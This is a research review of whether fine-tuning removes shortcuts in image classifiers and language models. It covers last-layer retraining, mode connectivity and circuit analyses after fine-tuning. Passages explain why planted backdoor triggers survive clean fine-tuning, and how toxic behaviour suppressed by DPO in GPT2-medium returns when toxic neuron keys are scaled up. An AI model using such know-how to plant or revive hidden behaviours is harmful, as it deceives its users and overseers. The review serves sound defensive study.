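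Without the omitted runs, a reader could conclude that ordinary fine-tuning cannot remove the shortcut, because the paper's own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, does better on both randomised tests than the first four methods in the table. The omitted runs did remove it, though they also lost much of the benefit of the original training. That loss is large with 2,500 images, but someone with 50,000 clean images, as in the learning-rate study, might find it acceptable.

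### Cue share and other datasets

Models originally trained with a higher cue share often rely less on the cue after fine-tuning, as measured by their image-randomised scores, where higher means more reliance.

| Dataset | Method | 60% cues | 70% cues | 80% cues | 90% cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Medium rate | 83.4 | 78.6 | 63.6 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small rate | 90.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
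| CIFAR-10 | Last-layer retraining | 57.1 | 65.8 | 53.2 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing then fine-tuning | 70.7 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Medium rate | 85.3 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small rate | 93.6 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last-layer retraining | 89.0 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear probing then fine-tuning | 82.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 19.6 |
| Dominoes | Medium rate | 56.1 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 57.5 |
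| Dominoes | Small rate | 62.4 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 65.6 |
| Dominoes | Last-layer retraining | 53.0 | 54.7 | 46.6 | 39.0 |
| Dominoes | Linear probing then fine-tuning | 51.8 | 50.9 | 39.1 | 26.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the score at the medium rate falls from 83.4% to 46.6% as the cue share rises. This may be because the original training included fewer photographs without a cue, with 19,000 at a share of 60% and only 4,750 at 90%. The network trained at 90% has more to learn from the clean images, so fine-tuning probably changes it more. The perfect cue would then be the extreme case of the same trend.

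The sharp drop on CIFAR-100 is less encouraging, because the network has become bad at using the cue but the cue still affects its predictions. At a cue share of 90%, the network fine-tuned at a small rate scores only 39.4% even when the cue is kept, compared with 99.6% at a share of 80%. A random cue still lowers its accuracy, from 24.5% without a cue to 4.9%. A low image-randomised score therefore does not establish that a network ignores the cue.

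On Dominoes, ordinary fine-tuning leaves reliance on the garment roughly constant. The medium-rate network at a 90% share scores 68.8% on photographs alone and 40.0% when each is paired with a random garment. Part of that drop comes from adding an unfamiliar picture, which also lowered the accuracy of the network trained from scratch. But the medium-rate network still relies on the garment, since it scores 57.5% when only the garment indicates the answer, while the network trained from scratch scores 10.8%.

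### Why cue-free data may not be enough

Lubana and colleagues attribute the failure to the model staying in its original loss basin. *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an earlier abstract from the same team, reports that ordinary fine-tuning yields linearly connected solutions "and hence is unable to induce relevant invariances". A simpler explanation is that data without the cue contains no evidence against relying on it.

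One network might always ignore the box, while another follows the box if there is one and otherwise uses the photograph. If they recognise photographs equally well, they give the same answers on every image without a box and have the same loss on those images, so the data does not favour the network that ignores the box. The starting weights and side effects of training determine which of the two networks fine-tuning produces.

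The model with two weights makes this explicit. Its output is a·s + b·c, where the core attribute s equals the label y and c is the shortcut. The squared loss on one example is (a·s + b·c − y)², and its gradient with respect to b is

2c·(a·s + b·c − y).

On cue-free data c = 0, so this gradient is zero and b never changes, whatever the learning rate. A model that starts at (a, b) = (0, 1) can learn the core attribute and reach (1, 1). If the cue then returns and contradicts the core attribute, their contributions cancel and the output is 0.

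On decorrelated data, where c is present but random, the average loss is (a − 1)² + b². The gradient with respect to b is now 2b, so a step of size 0.1 multiplies b by 0.8. After ten steps, b has shrunk to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

On the original biased data, where s and c both equal the label, the loss is (a + b − 1)². This function is convex, so there is no barrier on the straight line between any two models. Fine-tuning therefore crosses no barrier, whether it removes the shortcut (on decorrelated data) or keeps it (on cue-free data).

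This model is only an illustration. If it trained from (0, 0) on a mixture of cued and cue-free examples, it would use the shortcut at first but end at (1, 0), where it no longer relies on the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues' networks trained on such mixtures and learned to follow the cue when it was present. Unlike a deep network, this model cannot represent that rule, because it is only a sum of two terms.

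The argument holds more generally for linear classifiers. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, point out that each gradient step changes the weights by a multiple of an input from the new data, so the weights can change only within the span of those inputs. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the weights cannot change in some directions, and a bias along one of them survives fine-tuning. The theory in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* likewise implies that a network's features change only for inputs in the span of the training data.

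Researchers who study backdoors have given a similar explanation for deep networks. A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants in a network during training and activates with a trigger, such as a small yellow square. According to *Fine-Pruning* (2018), the neurons that detect the trigger are inactive on clean images, so their gradients are close to zero and fine-tuning hardly affects them. The paper's method deletes the neurons that clean images do not activate and then fine-tunes the rest. According to *BAN* (2024), too, fine-tuning fails because clean data does not activate the backdoor. Its method fine-tunes the network while disturbing the neurons with noise chosen to increase the loss.

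*Fine-Pruning* also connects this explanation with the loss landscape. For a backdoor to survive, the attacker has to supply starting weights near a minimum of the clean-data loss that preserves the backdoor. Such a minimum is easy to find if the clean-data loss does not depend on the backdoor. So fine-tuning may stop in a nearby basin with the shortcut intact because the data contain no evidence that would push the model elsewhere.

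Missing evidence cannot fully explain what happens in a deep network. In the two-weight model the learning rate makes no difference to b, whereas Lubana and colleagues considerably reduced the network's reliance on the cue with a medium rate and removed it with a large one. One reason may be that the network uses some of the same weights to process the cue and the photograph. Each first-layer filter in a VGG-13 covers a patch of 3×3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights, and ordinary photographs contain patches varied enough to change all of them. Training on photographs can therefore accidentally disrupt the network's detection of the box, and a higher learning rate disrupts it more.

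Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, may also contribute. Lubana and colleagues trained their networks with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.9, in batches of 256. If they kept these settings for fine-tuning on 50,000 images, a weight with no gradient would shrink to about 42% of its original size on the schedule with the large learning rate, 92% on the medium one and 99% on the small one. Layers that normalise their activations could undo some of this effect. Still, a large learning rate could weaken an unused cue detector even if the data contained no information about the cue.

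### Separating the two explanations

Separating the effects of data and geometry requires varying them independently. The learning-rate study used the same kind of data throughout, but Salman and colleagues varied the data in an experiment that comes close to what is needed.

Researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the result, and adapted it to other image tasks. To measure its remaining reliance on the square, they counted how often adding one to a correctly classified picture made the network misclassify it. When the new training data contained no squares, the network remained more sensitive to them than a network whose original training data had none, even after they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect was larger when they trained only the last layer. When they spread squares evenly over the new classes, fine-tuning all the weights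 removed the reliance, but training only the last layer did not fully remove it.

The same thing happened with a less artificial shortcut. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. They then fine-tuned it on 485 cats and 485 dogs with no people in the pictures. A person in the picture still strongly affected its answers, whether they fine-tuned all the weights or only the last layer.

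These experiments support the explanation from missing evidence, with two reservations. Other architectures seemed to retain less of the yellow-square bias than ResNet-18 when the team fine-tuned all their weights on clean data, so the bias does not always persist to the same degree when the trigger is absent. The comparison also measures only sensitivity to the square, so it does not show whether the successfully corrected network had crossed a loss barrier.

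Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, suggest that biases persisted in Salman and colleagues' models after fine-tuning on unbiased data because some layers were frozen. This explanation fits the runs with evenly spread squares, but not the runs without squares, where some bias survived even when every weight could change.

Wang and Russakovsky's own experiments used a shortcut that is always present in the data. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in photographs of faces, then fine-tuned all its weights to recognise attributes such as earrings or bags under the eyes. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the original training increased the gender gap in false positives for four of eleven attributes. The effect disappeared as the number of fine-tuning images grew, at about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. They chose the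 learning rate by validation loss from values between 0.001 and 0.1, so some runs may have used a rate large enough to leave the basin.

A decisive experiment would fine-tune copies of one network that relies on a cue, using the same photographs, the same small learning rate and the same number of steps. One copy would see the photographs without boxes and another with boxes in random positions. The experimenter would then test whether each copy relies on the cue and whether a loss barrier separates it from the original network. The two explanations predict different results in two of the four possible situations.

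| Fine-tuning data | Barrier to the original network | If the basin determines the mechanism | If the data determine the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | No | Shortcut stays | Shortcut stays |
| Random cue | No | Shortcut stays | Shortcut goes |
| No cue | Yes | Mechanism changes | Shortcut stays, unless training damages it by accident |
| Random cue | Yes | Mechanism changes | Shortcut goes |

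If fine-tuning with random cues removed the shortcut without producing a barrier, the deep network would have behaved like the two-weight model, and the basin could not be what protects the shortcut. If the shortcut disappeared only in runs that also produced a barrier, the result would favour Lubana and colleagues' view. The experimenter would still need further runs that penalise any barrier on the straight line between the fine-tuned and original networks, to test whether the shortcut can disappear without one.

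The experimenter should measure the barrier on biased training images that both networks fit well. If the corrected network fit the images poorly, the loss could climb steadily towards that network and hide a change of basin.

It is harder to produce a barrier without giving the network any information about the cue. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is unsuitable because it computes its barrier loss on images that contain the cue. A large learning rate avoids that problem but adds the accidental damage and weight decay already described. Another option, which *Fine-Pruning* suggests as a stronger defence against backdoors, is to add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning at a small learning rate. The experimenter would have to switch off weight decay and check that the network still classifies clean photographs better than one trained from scratch. Otherwise, the shortcut might have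 disappeared only because the noise erased most of what the network had learned.

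## Retraining on data that contradicts the shortcut

Training is more likely to remove a shortcut if the new data include pictures in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the final layer of biased networks on such data. On several standard datasets, this made the networks rely much less on the shortcut.

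### Last-layer retraining step by step

The method starts with a network that someone has trained in the usual way on biased data. For Waterbirds, this was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the bird pictures. The retraining then has four steps:

1. Sort some held-out examples into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. Keep the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
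2. Run these examples through the frozen network and record the activations that enter the final layer.
3. Discard the old final layer and train a new one on the recorded activations, using logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero.
4. Repeat with ten random samples and average the resulting weights.

In the balanced sample, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so a classifier that used only the background would be right half the time. The new layer therefore has to rely on activations that vary with the kind of bird.

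The team used the same design on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the model must tell blond hair from other hair. Only 1% of the training pictures show blond men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. They also tested BERT on two text datasets. In MNLI, words such as "no" and "never" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women.

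| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the averages weight each group by its share of the training data. The shortcut usually gives the right answer in that mixture, so a network that stops using it loses some average accuracy. The worst-group scores are close to the 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA that group DRO reached. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it is least accurate.

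### What the frozen layers already encode

A new final layer can only use information that the earlier layers provide. To check whether a network that relies on the background also encodes the bird, Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the label. On test pictures with both kinds of background, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. On birds against plain grey, it was 94.0%, almost the same as the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted.

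The background and the bird also contributed to the output almost independently. The team found that the logit for the bird alone and the logit for the background alone added up to roughly the logit for the full picture. If the final layer simply adds the two contributions, reducing the weight on the background leaves the bird's contribution intact.

Much of the ability to recognise birds came from ImageNet. When the team trained the network on Waterbirds from random weights, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. When they took an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds and trained only a new final layer, it reached 88.7%. On CelebA, which has far more pictures, last-layer retraining reached 85.0% without any pre-training.

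Retraining on balanced data also depended on features the network had already learned. The team reset and retrained different parts of the Waterbirds network on the balanced held-out pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when they retrained the last layer, 90.7% for the last block of layers, and 35.6% for the whole network. The held-out set was large enough for reweighting existing features but too small for learning good ones from scratch.

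### A changed mechanism without a barrier

Last-layer retraining bears directly on whether a network has to leave its basin to lose a shortcut. With the earlier layers frozen, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the final layer's weights, so there is no loss barrier between the original network and the retrained one, on any dataset. (Rescaling the activations does not affect this, because the final layer's weights can absorb it.)

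Kirichenko and colleagues did not discuss barriers, but their networks before and after retraining are linearly connected and rely on the background to very different degrees. Both classify pictures from the biased mixture well, with 98.1% accuracy before retraining and 94.2% after. It is a matter of judgement whether 94.2% is high enough to place them in the same basin, since the loss on the biased data may be somewhat higher after retraining. Still, no barrier separated the two networks, and retraining on contradicting data removed most of the shortcut's influence.

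This does not show that ordinary fine-tuning would take such a route. Retraining only the final layer removes the network's use of the shortcut, but the frozen layers encode the background exactly as before, so restoring the old final layer would bring the old behaviour back.

### Why retraining failed on artificial cues

In experiments by Lubana and colleagues, networks still relied strongly on the cue after last-layer retraining, but the retraining photographs lacked the cue and so provided no evidence against it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested artificial shortcuts with balanced data and got much better results. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour indicated the class in 99.5% of the training images. Retraining the last layer raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. Even when colour had always indicated the class in the initial training,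 accuracy after retraining was 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on randomly coloured digits.

The method has limits when the shortcut is perfect and much simpler than the core attribute. The team put a handwritten zero or one above a harder picture (another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck) that defined the label. When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new final layer could classify the lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. If they always agreed, how well this worked depended on the type of picture in the lower half.

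As a control, the team trained a network on the zeros and ones alone, then gave it a new final layer for the difficult pictures. It reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, although it had never trained on any of them. The networks trained on perfectly matched halves reached 99% on digits, but did only about as well as the control on clothing and vehicles. They had apparently learned little about clothing and vehicles beyond what features for recognising zeros and ones already provide.

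Lubana and colleagues' cues were also always correct when they appeared in training, unlike a background that is right 95% of the time. The network never had to recognise an object while ignoring a misleading box, so it might have learned to compute the object's shape only when there is no box. The final layer would then receive no information about shape from a picture with a box, and retraining that layer alone could not correct the answer. Lubana and colleagues' results do not show whether this happened. But Salman and colleagues found that their yellow square kept some influence after last-layer retraining, even on decorrelated data, which suggests that earlier layers can be part of the problem.

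### Where in the network the shortcut lies

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They used four architectures and three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit watermarked into the corner. For each dataset they made a clean version, in which the shortcut was present but did not predict the label, and a biased version, in which 127 of every 128 examples followed the shortcut. They divided each ImageNet-trained network into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer, and fine-tuned hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean data and others from biased data.

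One kind of hybrid measures what the paper calls the forgetting of core features. Its early blocks come from a biased network and its later blocks learn from clean data, so any extra errors are due to information that the early blocks have lost. When only the final layer learns from clean data, the hybrid closely resembles last-layer retraining. Across the architectures and datasets, this version removed 67–88% of the extra errors that biased training had caused.

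A ResNet-18 trained on clean Waterbirds pictures misclassified 2.1% of the clean test pictures, and one trained on biased pictures misclassified 18.2%. Retraining only the final layer on clean pictures removed 67% of the difference, lowering the error rate to about 7.4%. When the shortcut was a watermark, the same method removed 76–81% of the extra errors, so last-layer retraining can work on an artificial cue when the data contradict it.

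The opposite hybrid, in which the early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones from biased data, measures the encoding of the shortcut. When only the final layer learned from biased data, the extra errors almost disappeared for Waterbirds and the watermarks. On CelebA, between 82% and nearly all of them disappeared, depending on the architecture. A biased final layer therefore does little harm unless the earlier layers represent the shortcut in a form it can easily use.

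No single block accounts for either process. In the ResNet-18 trained on watermarks, making one block clean and leaving the rest biased removed at most 66% of the extra errors. Making one block biased in an otherwise clean network restored at most 5%. The reductions from cleaning each block separately add up to about 144%, so the blocks' effects overlap.

Retraining only the last layer can therefore repair most of the damage, but the remaining 12–33% comes from features that the earlier layers no longer provide in a usable form. This share could be larger in practice, because Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the clean final layer alongside the biased blocks on a full clean dataset, whereas someone correcting a finished network may have only a few hundred suitable examples.

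How much of a shortcut remains after retraining also depends on the shortcut. ImageNet networks often classify by texture, and Kirichenko and colleagues tried to correct this using pictures with replaced textures. On test pictures where shape and texture indicated different classes, training a new final layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures gave 81.4%.

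It is hard to say in advance which earlier layers to change. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that their networks encoded watermarks in earlier blocks than gender, and that their transformer tended to encode shortcuts earlier than their convolutional networks did. They recommend choosing the layers separately for each dataset and architecture.

### Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning

Training all the weights can change the earlier layers, but it can also damage useful features. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer. Averaged over ten datasets, fine-tuning was more accurate on new examples from the training source (85% against 83%) but less accurate on examples from other sources (59% against 66%).

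They explain the loss as feature distortion, which a small example illustrates. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and the network computes

v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the pre-trained features and v is the final layer. The features are already ideal, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the new final layer starts at v = 0. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ = 0.

Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1, so the network computes x₁ + x₂ correctly. Full fine-tuning changes both v and b₁, while b₂ receives no gradient. With very small steps, training ends at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Their product is 1, so the network is right on every training example, but it multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1. It makes errors on inputs that differ from the training data because fine-tuning changed b₁ but not b₂.

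Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning avoids this by finding a good final layer first. If v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, the error on the training examples is zero and the features do not change. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the two-stage method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy was about 1 point higher on the training source and 10 points higher on other sources.

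The theory assumes that the pre-trained features are good. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing on data from other sources when the features were worse, or when the other source closely resembled the training data. A method designed to preserve features is likely to preserve those that support a shortcut too. This fits Lubana and colleagues' finding that networks still followed the cue after the two-stage method. On balanced data, the first stage would amount to last-layer retraining, and the second could in principle correct some of the shortcut features that remain in the earlier layers.

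### Biases that survive a change of task

People often fine-tune a network for a new task, and they may not know which shortcuts it has already learned. Salman and colleagues tested whether such shortcuts persist, using networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. These networks associate a yellow circle with tennis balls and a mesh pattern with chain-link fences. The team fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, which contains neither class, and then placed the circle or the mesh over test pictures. Both patterns still skewed the networks' predictions, even when fine-tuning had changed all the weights. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not sensitive to the patterns.

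In another experiment, they trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA pictures in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. They then adapted it to pictures of only women, half of them old. The network still associated men with old age, whether they trained just the final layer or the whole network. Some of the association remained even when they trained a new final layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women.

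This last result is compatible with the success of last-layer retraining on CelebA hair colour. Retraining can greatly reduce a bias without eliminating it, and the hair-colour network also kept a three-point gap between its average and its worst group. Age may be harder to recognise than hair colour, which would make gender relatively more useful to the final layer.

For language models, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that the fine-tuning data affected gender bias more than the pre-trained model did. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to infer people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". Reducing the gender associations in the pre-trained model hardly changed this gap. Models without pre-training showed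 a very similar pattern across occupations (correlation 0.93). In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's fine-tuning biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's relative success on women, while a large reduction in the pre-trained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Changing the fine-tuning data did not help much either. Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, and the differences between occupations remained almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). This may not mean that decorrelated data failed, because the team compared accuracy on different people's biographies instead of changing the gender in one biography and checking whether the answer changed. Women and men in the same occupation may describe their work differently, so a gap could persist even if the classifier ignored gender. The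 team also notes that balancing the counts does not alter the contexts in which words appear.

Their second task gives clearer evidence that pre-training matters. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments after deleting every training comment that mentioned certain identities, such as "gay". This removed the original pattern of bias from the model without pre-training, but the pattern stayed nearly the same in the pre-trained model, with a correlation of 0.93. The pre-trained model also classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. As with cue-free photographs, the new data did not correct what the model had already learned.

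Correcting a model before fine-tuning it on a new task may work better if the correction is also done by fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a two-stage procedure that fine-tunes a model on one task with an objective that reduces bias, then on another task without that objective. According to Steed and colleagues, the first stage can reduce bias in the later task.

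### How much contradicting data is enough

The amount of contradicting data a network needs depends on how easily it can extract the core attribute. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, start from a puzzle about BERT trained on MNLI. BERT learns to treat word overlap between two sentences as a sign that the second follows from the first, even though 10% of the training examples with overlapping words contradict this shortcut and a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

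They measured extractability as the number of bits needed to transmit an attribute's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender and receiver train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. If the classifier learns the attribute quickly, the labels take few bits to send.

They then trained small networks on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, and the core attribute varied between experiments. They replaced some of the sequences with ones that contained a 2 but lacked the core attribute. When the core attribute was the presence of the number 1, which took about as few bits as the shortcut, 200 such sequences (0.1% of the data) were enough to bring the error to zero. When the core attribute was that the first and last numbers matched, which took about a thousand times as many bits, the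 networks still failed even when a large share of the sequences contradicted the shortcut.

The team repeated the test with pre-trained language models on 20 sets of generated English sentences and reported significant correlations that support the same relationship. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference when training uses a reward instead of labels. In vision, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks sometimes preferred an attribute linearly related to the label over a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related to it.

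Last-layer retraining can work with so few examples partly because, after good pre-training, the final layer can often extract the bird about as easily as the background. In one version of their experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced samples from the Waterbirds training set, where the smallest group has 56 pictures. Each sample therefore had 56 pictures from each of the four groups, or 224 in total, half of them with a misleading background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.2%, though they used additional labelled pictures to choose the strength of the penalty.

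Exceptions may be more useful for retraining if the network has not yet seen them. Leaving all the exceptions out of the original training and using them only to retrain the final layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on CelebA, compared with 80.7% when the network had already trained on them. A network that has memorised an exception can classify it correctly without using the core attribute, so that example has less effect on the retrained layer. On Waterbirds, the two approaches performed about equally.

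Contradicting examples also help during the original training, but a small share leaves much of the shortcut in place. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's watermark experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on clean data had an error rate of 4.3%. The error rate was 25.3% when one training picture in 128 had a random watermark and the rest had watermarks that matched their labels. It fell to 11.5% when the share of random watermarks was raised to one in 16.

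## What fine-tuning changes inside language models

Accuracy tests show whether fine-tuning changed a network's answers, but not whether the old computation is still there. Several groups have looked for that computation by comparing the same components of a language model before and after fine-tuning.

### Wrappers over existing abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a written program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings generated by a formal grammar. Lubana was a lead author of this study too, so it isn't independent of the work on cues.

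In the main experiment, a model learned to count the letters a, b and c in a string, with special tokens indicating which letter to count. The team then fine-tuned it to count only b, at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pre-training learning rate. They added a shortcut to the fine-tuning data by making b occur exactly once more than a in a chosen share of the strings. In "abbab", for example, a model can get the right answer by counting the three b's or by counting the two a's and adding one.

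The method the model learned depended on its pre-training. If only 0.1% of the counting examples in pre-training had required counting b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the correlation held. If pre-training had covered b better, the model learned to count b properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the correlation. This fits Lovering and colleagues' finding that models rely on whichever attribute they can extract more easily.

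Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). Here f counts the a's and g adds one. The researchers looked for evidence of wrappers in three ways.

The researchers first pruned the fine-tuned model, removing the neurons whose deletion most improved its performance on the old task, counting occurrences of *a*. When the model had been fine-tuned at the small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and lowered accuracy on the new task. Removing so few neurons could hardly create the ability, so it had presumably survived fine-tuning.

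In most cases, a linear probe could also predict the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers about as well as from the original's. Its accuracy dropped only when the team used the larger learning rate on a model whose pre-training data contained very few requests for b.

Finally, they tested how quickly the models could relearn to count a. A model whose pre-training had covered b well needed 100 to 1,000 steps, while one that had rarely seen requests for b needed about 3,000. A comparison model, pre-trained to count b and then trained to count a, needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the larger learning rate. Some trace of the old ability therefore remained in every case, but in the models most likely to have learned the shortcut, it reduced the training needed by only about a third.

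Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. They define fine-tuning as training at a low learning rate, so their claim is limited to that case. In the Tracr model, the larger learning rate changed which letters the model attended to, but only when the data contained no shortcut. The fine-tuning data also never required the model to count a's, so, like cue-free photographs, it did not penalize the model for keeping its old ability.

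The team repeated the tests on models trained to write short children's stories, which they then fine-tuned to stop producing plot twists. When they only filtered the twists out of the fine-tuning data, the models still put a twist in 44% or 69% of their stories, depending on the learning rate. Adding a randomisation step brought this down to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the model fine-tuned at the larger learning rate put them in 56% of its stories, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories, so the individual figures are noisy. The loss curves, which are firmer evidence, show that the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

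### Toxic text after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a different kind of bypass in GPT2-medium, an older 24-layer language model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to avoid toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference.

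Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers has a key vector k and a value vector v. When the model's internal state is x, the neuron's activation depends on x·k, and the neuron adds v, scaled by its activation, to the state. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that make insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the state in the last layer reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

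DPO reduced the score to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the state away from the toxic keys, so the toxic neurons fired less.

To show that the toxic behaviour was still available, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the toxic keys by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, without harming the model's general ability to predict text. If the match between a state and a key has fallen from 2 to 0.2, multiplying the key by ten brings it back to 2. But the same change might also make the original model more toxic, and they don't report testing this. The result therefore shows that the toxic vectors still work, but doesn't establish that a tenfold boost exactly reverses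 what DPO did.

### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced one in Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The task was to read which of seven boxes each object was in, then complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The paper compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic. Goat was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, while FLoat had all its weights trained.

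The circuit was found by replacing the signal between two components with the signal from an unrelated input and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. It contains 72 attention heads in four groups. Together the heads locate the right object in the text, pass on its position, and use that position to retrieve the object's name.

They then tested the same 72 heads in each model, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

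| Model | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads alone | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. In the two models trained on arithmetic, the old circuit did better than the full original Llama. When the team searched these models again from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

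Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Copying only the output of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning improved the fetching step, but these heads come last in the circuit, so their output also reflects any improvement made earlier in it. The transfer does show that Llama can use the fine-tuned models' representations directly.

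A later study, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), emphasises how fine-tuning changes circuits. The team chose mathematical tasks that their models did badly at first, such as addition, sequences and least common multiples. Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on these tasks rose from 16–40% to 79–100% after full fine-tuning. The team scored each connection between components by estimating how much corrupting its signal would change the loss, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. From one checkpoint to the next, the circuit's connections changed two to three times as fast as its components. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers.

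*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) applies a related gradient-based score to the connections in models fine-tuned with rewards. According to its title, this fine-tuning also changes the circuitry, making activations more intense and more diverse.

### Why the accounts differ

| Study | Ability before fine-tuning | Main change reported |
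|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Old task mastered, new task weak | A few neurons, often in later layers |
| Lee and colleagues | Toxic text readily produced | Tiny changes spread over many layers |
| Prakash and colleagues | 66% accuracy | Old circuit kept, about 100 heads added |
| Wang and colleagues | 16–40% accuracy | Connections rearranged |

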